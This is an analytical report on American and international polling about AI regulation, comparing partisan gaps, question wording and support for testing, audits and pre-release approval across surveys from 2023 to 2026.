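To learn what the rewriting changed, the pollster would give a random half of the sample the old item and the other half the new one. This makes it easy to compare overall support, but much harder to compare the party gap. Each half of the institute's sample would contain about 180 Democrats and 170 Republicans, and with its design effect, the margin of error on a change in the party gap would be about 20 points. Detecting a change of 10 points would take around 4,000 respondents.

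## General support for regulating AI, by party and by ideology

Between 2025 and October 2026, eight organisations asked Americans whether they wanted AI regulated, without naming a specific measure, and broke the answers down by party. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were in favour in all nine surveys. The party gap varied in size and direction. Democrats were 24 points more supportive than Republicans in one survey, while Republicans were 5 points more supportive in another conducted during the same weeks.

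### Keeping rules and writing strict ones

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on AI and national competitiveness, asked adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

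This result is good evidence that people will accept some delay, because the question mentioned the delay. It is weaker evidence of demand for new laws, because "maintain" implies that adequate rules already exist, and the United States had few federal rules written for AI. Vigers and Lall note that the poll didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep. Almost everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but 54% wanted the government to write them and 53% wanted companies to write a shared set, so some people evidently chose both.

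In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used stronger wording, asking whether the government should strictly regulate AI. Overall, 58% agreed, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the parties are "of one mind", which overstates the agreement given the 12-point gap.

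They also report that party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. Most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the ordinary difference between the parties. It means comparing, for example, conservative Democrats with conservative Republicans. The result suggests that party adds little to what ideology and background already predict, but there is still a 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans overall.

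### Opposite gaps in the same weeks

Vanderbilt University polled 1,032 adults from 20 to 23 February 2026. According to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, conducted from 17 February to 20 March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

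The party gaps in the Annenberg and Vanderbilt surveys differ by 29 points. The margin of error is about 7 points on Annenberg's gap and probably 8 or 9 on Vanderbilt's, which makes it about 11 on the difference between them. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a 29-point difference. But Vanderbilt's 5-point Republican lead is within its own margin of error, so it doesn't establish that Republicans support regulation more than Democrats do.

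The two polls disagree mostly about Democrats. Their Democratic figures are 21 points apart, while their Republican figures are 8 points apart. The Vanderbilt poll's 56% is the lowest Democratic figure in the nine surveys.

Wording may explain this. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's actions, which in early 2026 largely meant the Trump administration's. A Democrat who disapproves of the administration has a reason to answer "too little" whatever their views on AI. Vanderbilt's question, as Axios describes it, was about regulating technology companies, not about the government's record. Some Democrats may also hesitate to give this administration more power, since Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats lacking confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026. The same distrust could therefore raise the Democratic figure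 in Annenberg's poll and lower it in Vanderbilt's.

### What "not a partisan issue" can mean

The Annenberg Public Policy Center announced its spring results in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, in which the research analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. says that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". The centre repeated the question between 16 June and 19 July and published both sets of answers.

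| Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, February–March | 77% | 13% | 9% |
| Democrats, June–July | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Republicans, February–March | 53% | 38% | 7% |
| Republicans, June–July | 58% | 31% | 9% |

Support was bipartisan in the sense that a majority of each party favored regulating AI. The Republican majority was uncertain in the spring, when support was 53% with a margin of error between 5 and 6 points, and more certain in the summer, when support was 58%. The gap between the parties was not small, at 24 points in the first survey and 22 in the second. The question did not measure strength of feeling, so the results can't show whether the two parties feel equally strongly.

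In both surveys, fewer than one in ten respondents in each party said the government has regulated AI too much. Republicans who don't want more regulation are mostly satisfied with the present amount, so they might oppose a new law but would not necessarily support repealing existing ones.

The 5-point rise among Republicans may be noise. In the whole sample, the share answering "too little" rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.1 to +7.2 points. The center interviewed 1,241 people both times, and comparing each person's two answers gives a more precise estimate, but its confidence interval also includes zero. The survey did detect a larger change over the same period, a 12-point rise in opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area, which was well outside the margin of error.

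Patterson's colleague Matt Levendusky claims, more defensibly, that AI is less polarised than almost every other issue. The centre asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. A question that names two presidential candidates mostly measures loyalty to them, so the comparison between issues is more informative than any single gap.

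Views on AI regulation differed more by people's expectations of AI than by party. In the spring figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had regulated it too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. That 40-point difference is between the two ends of a five-point scale, and only 84 people were at the optimistic end.

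### How much regulation, and which voters want it

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked 2,840 registered voters how much the government should regulate AI. Overall, 57% wanted significant regulation, 34% wanted some and 9% preferred minimal regulation. Among Democrats, 65% wanted significant regulation, compared with 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents. Of the industries in the survey, only pharmaceuticals had more support for significant regulation than AI, which ranked above social media, casinos, sports betting and stock trading. AI and pharmaceuticals were also the only two industries that a majority of Republicans wanted to regulate significantly.

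Verasight calls an 11-point difference between the parties "large", while Eichen and colleagues treat a 12-point gap as agreement and Patterson calls a gap of more than 22 points non-partisan. Writers have no agreed threshold for these words, which is a good reason to quote the percentages.

Verasight also used commercial voter files to check who had voted. Of those who voted in the 2024 general election, 59% wanted significant regulation, compared with 50% of registered people who did not vote. The overall figure implies roughly 600 non-voters, enough to put the 9-point difference outside the margin of error. Among people who had voted in primaries, the share was 71%. A legislator's voters, especially those who vote in primaries, may therefore want more regulation than a poll of all adults suggests. However, party, age and education all affect who votes, and Verasight's comparison doesn't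 separate their effects from that of voting.

In May 2026 Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file, about regulating AI. Forty percent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. Eighty percent said protecting the public interest should take priority over promoting innovation, while 19% said the reverse. Those who prioritized the public interest included 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans.

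The 6-point party gap is within the margin of error or very close to it. But the phrase "public interest" makes one option sound better, and someone who thinks light regulation serves the public best could sincerely choose it. Slightly more of the same voters assigned a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the tech industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). The result is best read as showing what voters think rules should be for, not who should make them or how strict they should be.

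### The figures in autumn 2026

Demand for regulation was higher in the October surveys. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in which 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The figure was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans and 72% among independents and others. It was 73% among people who use AI every day.

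These figures are higher than Annenberg's summer results in both parties, by 6 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Different panels may account for some of the difference, but part of it is probably a real increase. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up 6 points from December 2025. The October figures were 74% for Democrats, 61% for Republicans and 56% for independents.

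| Survey | Date | What respondents chose | Democrats | Republicans | Higher party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | 2025 | Keep rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | Democrats by 9 |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | Strict regulation | 66% | 54% | Democrats by 12 |
| Vanderbilt, from Axios | February 2026 | Regulate AI | 56% | 61% | Republicans by 5 |
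| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | Democrats by 24 |
| Verasight | Published April 2026 | Significant regulation | 65% | 54% | Democrats by 11 |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Public interest over innovation | 83% | 77% | Democrats by 6 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | Democrats by 22 |
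| USC, from Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October 2026 | Government is doing too little | 86% | 68% | Democrats by 18 |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | More regulation | 74% | 61% | Democrats by 13 |

The three widest gaps all come from questions about whether the government has done too little. They average 21 points, compared with about 8 for the other six surveys. This supports the idea that part of the gap reflects Democrats' view of the present government, although two of the three surveys mostly interviewed the same people. Researchers could test this idea by randomly splitting one sample in half and asking each half one kind of question.

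The Republican column is more useful for checking a claim. Four of its figures are between 53% and 58%, majorities that a small change in wording or sample could remove. The two highest, 79% and 77%, come from questions that asked people to weigh rules or the public interest against a competing goal, not whether the government should regulate more than it does.

### Ideology in seven countries

None of these surveys shows how support varies from left to right. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg published in July 2026, measured ideology but did not ask about party. Dynata interviewed 14,239 adults for the study in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents came from opt-in panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

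Respondents first rated their agreement with the statement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. Country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

The conjoint experiment came next. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals had three features, each with two versions:

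- The purpose was either to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

The survey software assigned the versions at random, so the effect of each feature is the difference between how often people chose proposals with one version and how often they chose proposals with the other.

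| Effect on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points | All seven countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.5 | +16.8 |
| Government instead of technology firms | +2.9 | +2.8 |
| International instead of national | +2.9 | +0.4 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the American one for international rules, which is indistinguishable from zero.

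A 12-point effect is on a different scale from the 80% to 19% result in the Fox News poll, so it may look weaker by comparison than it is. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so respondents could not show a preference between purposes. For the overall effect to be 12.5 points, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time when the purposes differed. The equivalent for the United States is about 65%.

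That is still well short of 80%, partly because the other two features also influenced people's choices. Careless answers also pull every result towards 50%, and 43.5% of the American respondents failed a demanding attention check. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

### How the study measured left and right

After the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether incomes should be more equal or depend more on individual effort, whether business should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments or people themselves should make sure that everyone is provided for. Respondents answered each question on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the three answers and rounded the result, then counted 1 to 3 as left, 4 as centre and 5 to 7 as right.

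Support for regulation barely varied with this left-right index. With other characteristics held constant, people on the left scored 0.09 points higher than those in the centre on the seven-point agreement scale, and people on the right scored 0.04 points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity.

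The experiment gave a similar result. Lundgren and Tallberg predicted, before collecting the data, that people on the left would have a stronger preference for government over company rules. They found only modest differences, and ideology made little difference to preferences on the other two features either. But people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, had a stronger preference for safety. People who wanted their country to work with others even at some cost to its sovereignty preferred international rules, while those who did not had almost no preference.

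### Why the United States could differ

Lundgren and Tallberg's model estimates a single effect of ideology across all seven countries, although it lets the average level of support differ between them. The estimated difference between left and right is 0.13 points. Because Americans are about one-seventh of the sample, a difference of roughly 0.9 points in the United States and none elsewhere would produce about the same figure. Opposite effects in two countries could also cancel out. The study therefore neither rules out nor provides evidence of a substantial ideological divide among Americans.

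The index also leaves out much of what Americans mean by "conservative" and "liberal". Its three questions are all about economics, so it omits immigration, abortion, religion and guns. A self-described conservative who voted for Trump and wants the government to do more for workers could score in the centre or on the left. The index also doesn't measure whether people identify with conservatives or liberals as a group, and some people take their positions from the group they identify with.

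Ideology may matter even where it doesn't predict people's answers to a broad question about regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* argues that people's ideological starting points, along with their trust in institutions and experience of technology, influence whether they see regulation as protective, burdensome or merely symbolic.

There is much less American evidence on AI regulation by self-described ideology than by party, but it points in the same direction. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Matthew O'Shaughnessy and others in which people who rated themselves more conservative were slightly less likely to support regulating AI. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose careful development. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to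 choose it, though majorities "across the board" did.

### British parties

The British figures that Dreksler and colleagues collected show almost no difference between supporters of the two main parties. In October 2023, 48% of Conservative supporters and 46% of Labour supporters thought the UK government should do more to tackle the risks from AI. Similarly, 61% of Conservative supporters and 57% of Labour supporters favoured oversight of AI with superhuman abilities. Supporters of the right-wing party were slightly more in favour of government action, the opposite of the pattern in the United States.

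The Conservatives were in power at the time, so their supporters were asking for more from their own government. In 2026, by contrast, American Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to say that a Republican administration had done too little. The Conservative supporters' answers show that people don't always judge their own party leniently on AI, at least before the parties have taken opposing positions.

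Britain's figures fit Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that ideology matters little, but the figures are three years old and predate much of the public debate about AI. Germany is the only European Union member in the seven-country study. Because the ideology results combine all the countries, they don't show whether the German left and right agree.

### Whether the party divide is growing

In a review published in January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues concluded that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to favour regulating AI. They warned that AI "may" become more politicised and opinion more polarised, but they did not find that the divide had grown, so citing the review as evidence of a widening gap is a misreading.

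The party gaps the review lists are nonetheless large. In a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 71% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans favoured federal regulation similar to that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. In October 2023, 78% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported President Biden's executive order on AI. The review also cites a January 2023 Monmouth University poll in which 55% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans favoured an FDA-like agency. It gives the same 55% figure for the whole public. At least one of these numbers is doubtful, because independents would have to be considerably more supportive than Democrats for all three to be right.

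The 30-point gap from July 2023 is wider than any in the table of recent surveys, so the figures do not show the gap growing steadily. The 2023 question was about an FDA-like regulator, a more specific and intrusive proposal than "more regulation", which could account for the difference. Democrats were keener than Republicans on federal regulation even in 2023, when a Democrat was president, so their lead can't come entirely from disapproval of Trump.

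Attitudes to AI itself have changed more clearly. In November 2021, according to the review, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, so the review describes Republicans as more likely to oppose both AI and its regulation. But in spring 2026, Annenberg found that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. In October, Navigator Research found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI. The surveys asked different questions, but the more worried party has changed from Republicans to Democrats.

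If perceived risk drives support for regulation, as it did in the seven-country study, this shift should widen the party gap. There is one faint sign of this. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) reported in Navigator's *Views of AI and data centers* in December 2025 that support for more regulation was similar regardless of party. Ten months later the gap was 13 points. But "similar" could have covered a gap of several points, and Annenberg's gap hardly changed between spring and summer.

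## Licensing, required testing and approval before release

American pollsters have rarely asked whether AI developers should need a licence. They ask about tests, audits and the power to stop a release, and majorities in both parties usually approve. These results are evidence about licensing only when the question described a government body that could withhold permission, and many of the questions did not.

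### From disclosure to a licence

Proposals for checking AI models differ in how much control they take away from the developer. From roughly the mildest to the strictest, they are:

- **Disclosure.** The developer publishes information, such as the results of its safety tests, or hands it to the government.
- **Voluntary testing.** Outsiders test a model if the developer agrees.
- **Required testing.** The law obliges the developer to have a model tested, but a bad result need not stop the release.
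- **Audit.** An outsider examines a system, often one already in use, and the company may have to fix what the auditor finds.
- **Government approval.** A model stays off the market until a government body clears it.
- **A licence to develop.** The developer needs permission before it builds the model at all.

The last two both count as licensing, because the developer needs permission under either.

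Several polls ask about a power to block or delay a release, which is easy to confuse with required approval. A government with the power to block has to find a danger first, so an agency with too few staff lets models through by default. If approval is required, the same agency delays every release because developers have to wait for clearance. Someone could reasonably support a power to block and oppose an approval rule.

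The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026. Its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that at least 80% of each party supported publishing safety-test results, independent review and a federal power to block risky systems. The answer options ranged from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and the published shares include no category for people who were unsure, which raises the support figures.

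| Measure | What the poll asked about | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishing safety-test results (Verasight, June 2026) | 90% | 88% |
| Voluntary testing | Permanent legal status for the federal office that tests models by agreement (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 67% | 66% |
| Required testing | Independent security testing required by law (ARI, May 2026) | not asked | 71% |
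| Audit | Audits of systems that make decisions about people (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) | 78% | 82% |
| Power to block | Blocking a system found to pose a risk (Verasight, June 2026) | 83% | 80% |
| Approval | Certification by a government board (AI Policy Institute, January 2025) | 74% | 74% |
| Licence to develop | None of these US polls asked | – | – |

Support doesn't fall steadily as the measures in the table get stricter, but the table can't show that people are indifferent to strictness, because the question formats differed. The lowest figures come from a question that gave opponents' reasons and offered "not sure" as an answer, and the highest come from questions that did neither. To find where support drops, a survey would need to split its sample, ask each group about a different measure, and use the same question format throughout.

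The only poll here that mentions a licence is British, so it doesn't show what Democrats and Republicans think. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports a YouGov survey in which 71% supported a "licensing regime", which ControlAI was campaigning for. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, presented the survey as evidence that the British public wants much stricter rules than its government does.

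### The Maryland survey

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people on a policy before asking what they think of it. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels this way between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

The briefing began with what AI can do, including its promise for new medicines and economic growth. It then listed problems, such as programs that had broken regulations or treated some groups worse than others. It explained that a government can act after a product has harmed people or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

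The first proposal would require a test for any new AI program that makes decisions that significantly affect people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government, or an outside body it had verified, would check whether the program followed regulations and professional standards, protected data and avoided unintended bias. A program that failed would not get approval for general use. The researchers call this "pre-testing", but that last condition makes it closer to an approval requirement than to a plain testing requirement.

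Respondents then rated ten arguments, alternating between five in favour and five against. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text beforehand. Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument in favour convincing. The argument most often rated "very convincing" (by 47%) described a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Fewer respondents found the arguments against convincing, but a majority found each of them at least somewhat convincing.

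| Argument against the required test | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem; caution raises prices and hurts innovation | 60% | 57% | 65% |
| Industry can test faster than government | 64% | 60% | 69% |
| Existing laws already hold companies liable | 62% | 60% | 66% |
| Companies that harm customers lose them, so the market will fix it | 59% | 54% | 66% |
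| Federal bureaucrats would gain excessive power and insert their own bias | 69% | 69% | 73% |

After all this, 79% favoured the test and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. The 3-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is within the margin of error.

Republicans found the opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did, by an average of 8 points, while both parties found the supporting arguments equally convincing. Republicans still ended up at least as supportive as Democrats, so the opposing arguments seem to have done little to divide the parties. However, the researchers did not measure opinion before the briefing, so how much the arguments changed anyone's opinion is unknown.

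Respondents also readily rated arguments as convincing. At least 43% found convincing both the argument that the government should act before harm occurs and the argument that it should wait for clear evidence of a problem. Some of them may have seen merit on both sides, and others were probably agreeing with whatever they read.

Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and 70% rated it above 5. At least 9% of the sample therefore favoured the proposal but found it tolerable at best.

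Support for audits was about as high as for the test. The proposal would let the government audit decision-making programs already in use, or hire someone to do so, and would require the company to fix any problems. Overall, 78% of respondents favoured it, including 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats. A third proposal would make companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained such a program and where the data came from. In all, 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats favoured it, even though 66% of respondents found it convincing that the government should have to go to a judge first. This disclosure would be to officials, unlike the public disclosure in Verasight's poll.

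Support for the test varied more by education and by state than by party. It was 75% among people with a high-school education or less and 93% among those with postgraduate degrees. It was also lower among the quarter of respondents living in the most Republican states (74%) than among the quarter in the most Democratic ones (85%), even though Republicans as a group were not less supportive. Income and education may explain part of the difference between states, since support rose with both.

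The survey often doesn't match the debates in which people cite it. Its three testing, audit and disclosure proposals covered programs that make decisions about people, and the tests checked for bias, lawbreaking and weak data protection. Advocates of rules for the most advanced general models mostly worry about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The briefing described such dangers as long-term or hypothetical and set them aside before presenting the test. Because the Maryland proposal's coverage depends on what people use a program for, it can include a loan-scoring program but exclude a far more powerful chatbot.

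### The party gap changed direction after 2024

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that support for the test "has barely changed" since the researchers ran the same exercise in February 2024. This is true of total support, which was 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, but the party figures in the Program's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) show that two larger changes cancelled out.

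| Proposal | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2025 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before use | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Audit of systems in use | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training to government | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |

Democrats had led by 12 points on the test and 14 on disclosure. A year and a half later, Republicans were level or slightly ahead on all three. The gaps changed by between 12 and 15 points, which exceeds the margin of error of around 6 points for such a change if each party made up about two-fifths of both samples.

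The obvious explanation is that the president was a Democrat in 2024 and a Republican in 2025, and people are more willing to give powers to a government run by their own party. But the samples also changed, from 3,610 registered voters on one company's panel to 1,202 adults on other companies' panels. Surveying adults instead of voters probably wouldn't move the two parties in opposite directions, but using different panels might. Wording does not explain the shift on required testing, at least, because the 2024 proposal was the same.

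Two comparisons from the AI Policy Institute support half of this explanation. The federal office that tests models by agreement began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The share of Republicans who wanted Congress to give the office permanent legal status rose from 48% in January 2025 to 66% in June 2026. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, 41% of Republicans supported regulation modelled on drug approval, and in June 2026, 64% preferred a drug-style review.

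The institute reworded its questions between polls, so part of each rise may reflect the new wording. But Republican support rose in all three comparisons, while Democratic support fell only in Maryland's. In the institute's polls, Democratic support rose slightly, from 63% to 67% on the testing office and from 71% to 76% on the drug comparison. The evidence is therefore stronger that Republicans have become more supportive of federal checks under their own president than that Democrats have become less supportive.

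### Testing as a White House proposal

In spring 2026 the White House began considering a formal review of advanced models before release. Two groups that favour such checks commissioned polls within days of each other, and both polls told respondents that the idea came from the White House.

ARI polled 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May, excluding independents who lean Republican. Given three options, 71% chose independent security testing required by law for the most advanced systems, 17% chose voluntary testing by companies, and 12% chose release without any mandatory or voluntary standards.

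Before the question on testing, ARI had already asked about terrorism and Trump's testing plan. It had also cited Trump's support for "some safeguards" and asked respondents to choose between two officials' slogans. They preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to make sure that "things stay safe" to former White House AI adviser David Sacks's wish to "let the private sector cook" by 71% to 12%. A sceptic would expect this earlier material to inflate support for testing.

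ARI's wording probably didn't affect its result much. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between required and voluntary review a month later, 62% of Republicans chose required review and 24% chose voluntary. ARI had no "unsure" option, and excluding unsure respondents from the institute's poll puts support for required review at 72%, almost exactly ARI's figure. But the institute's questionnaire also mentioned dangers and White House plans, so the match supports ARI's result without ruling out an effect from the wording.

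ARI's next question on the subject is much weaker. Respondents chose between a review "like how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates new medications" (50%), a rule that the government must approve systems before release (41%), and "neither" (9%). The first two options overlap, because the FDA's process is itself an approval process, and nobody could choose voluntary testing. The combined 91% is therefore weak evidence that so many Republicans want a strict government process. Since 29% had picked voluntary testing or none in the earlier question, at least 20% of the sample rejected a legal requirement in that question but accepted one in this question. They may have chosen the available option closest to their view.

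Among stricter measures, 85% of voters supported required audits by independent third parties, and 81% would let the government delay a model's release if national security experts had already found a serious cyber or biological threat. Voters who accept a delay in that case may still object to a rule that makes every developer wait.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans on 7 May. Among voters, 82% supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it (hence the report's "20 to 1") and 14% were neutral. Support was 90% among 2024 Trump voters and 79% among Harris voters. The researchers had predicted that Harris voters would be less supportive because of who was proposing it.

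The pollsters then asked, without mentioning the White House, whether AI systems should be evaluated for national security and for the well-being of children and families. The first kind of evaluation had the support of 88% of voters and the second 87%, with equal support among Trump and Harris voters. This fits the prediction, although the pollsters changed the substance of the question as well as the sponsor. Strong majorities also wanted evaluations for each of the eleven kinds of harm the poll listed. Voters who thought of testing as slow or expensive would presumably have rejected some of them.

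Toscano and Stone didn't ask about testing or licensing in the same institute's larger survey, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of support for testing. They asked about liability, the right of states to regulate, and whether employers should have to report layoffs caused by AI. Around 80% nationally wanted Congress to make companies liable for harm to children. On fines, 70% would impose major penalties on a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 43% on one whose AI gave a student wrong study help. Results were close to the national ones in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan, which all had large samples.

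Opponents of required approval usually propose liability instead, since it applies only after harm has occurred. Most voters probably see no conflict between the two and would support both. But high support for liability shouldn't be read as support for a check before release.

State samples are also weak evidence for some of the conclusions drawn from them. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) concludes that a Utah bill, HB 286, "will be popular with voters". The bill is a disclosure measure that would require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for reducing harm to children and the public. The roughly 500 Utah voters in the survey answered different questions, supporting states' right to regulate AI (63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats) and fines for most of the harms they were asked about. The prediction may well be right. The article cites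 a separate poll that found 90% support for the bill, but doesn't give the wording. The Democratic figure is also rough, because a sample of 500 in a heavily Republican state includes few Democrats.

### A government board that certifies models

The best-known American result on approval comes from a poll that the AI Policy Institute conducted for the news site Transformer. The institute interviewed 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January 2025, around Trump's inauguration. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% favoured safety mandates with approval before release, including 74% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans.

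The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) describes a "safety mandates" option that would require developers to implement safety measures and security standards. They could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that they had "properly accounted for extreme risks", including bioweapons and cyberattacks. Seven percent of respondents chose the alternative, no regulation of developers at all, and 20% were unsure.

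This option describes a licence to release without calling it one, so it is better evidence on licensing than any question about testing. But it combines the board with safety and security standards, and the alternative is an option hardly anyone likes. Respondents who wanted the standards but disliked the board had no better option to choose.

A later poll suggests that the board made little difference. In June 2026 the institute offered almost the same choice, but its option for regulation no longer included a board. Among respondents who chose a side, regulation drew 91% both with the board in 2025 and without it in 2026. When the alternative was a ban on more powerful systems, regulation drew 74% in 2025 and 76% in 2026. The samples and some of the wording differ, and opinion could have shifted in ways that hid an effect. But if many people felt strongly for or against government certification,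 removing it should have changed the results.

Other polls in the institute's series fit the same reading. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) covers 2,830 likely voters in ten closely fought House districts and 3,969 in eight states, seven of them won by Trump or narrowly contested. In both polls, 81% chose guardrails and no more than 8% chose no regulation. An earlier poll, reported in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, was a somewhat harder test because it offered four approaches at once. In that poll, 80% picked the approach with an oversight board. Voters clearly don't mind the board when it is attached to safety rules, but it is unknown how many would insist on it.

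### Delay, cost and the power of agencies

Critics of all these polls often say that people endorse "safety" because nobody tells them about the drawbacks. Testing could delay useful products and raise prices, and it would give officials a say over what companies may sell. About half of the surveys mentioned at least one of these drawbacks.

| Survey | Measure | Drawback mentioned | Democrats | Republicans |
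|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Test before use | Higher prices, slower innovation, power for bureaucrats | 81% | 84% |
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules | Slower development | 88% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Required cybersecurity | Burdensome rules, less innovation | 64% | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bill requiring safety tests | Slower innovation, government control | 72% | 72% |
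| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | Approval board | None | 74% | 74% |
| ARI, May 2026 | Required testing | None | not asked | 71% |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | White House vetting | None | 79% (Harris voters) | 90% (Trump voters) |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Power to block | None | 83% | 80% |

Majorities in both parties still support these measures in every question that mentions a drawback. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) likewise reports that a "vast majority" support independent safety benchmarks even when the question includes a trade-off.

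The January 2025 poll gives the clearest measure of how mentioning a drawback affects support, because the institute asked the same people about mandatory cybersecurity standards twice. The first time, it gave only the purpose, protection from theft by foreign adversaries, and 68% were in favour and 9% against. The second time, it added the argument that such rules are burdensome and deter innovation. Support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. Support dropped by 4 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, so the objection didn't open a party gap. However, people who have just supported a policy may want to stay consistent, which would make the measured drop too small.

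Comparing different polls suggests a larger effect. In the Institute for Family Studies' poll, which mentioned no drawback, 82% of voters supported the White House's review plan. Support was 65% in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which gave opponents' reasons. Some of that 17-point gap must come from differences in the samples and answer options. Together, the two comparisons suggest that naming the drawbacks lowers support by between a few points and about 15, which is not enough to remove a majority that started around 80%.

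The complaint therefore doesn't explain the majority support, but it is a much stronger objection to claims about how long a delay or how high a price people would accept. None of these surveys gave a figure for either. The Maryland respondents read that businesses would pass their costs on to consumers, which could mean a few cents or a doubled subscription.

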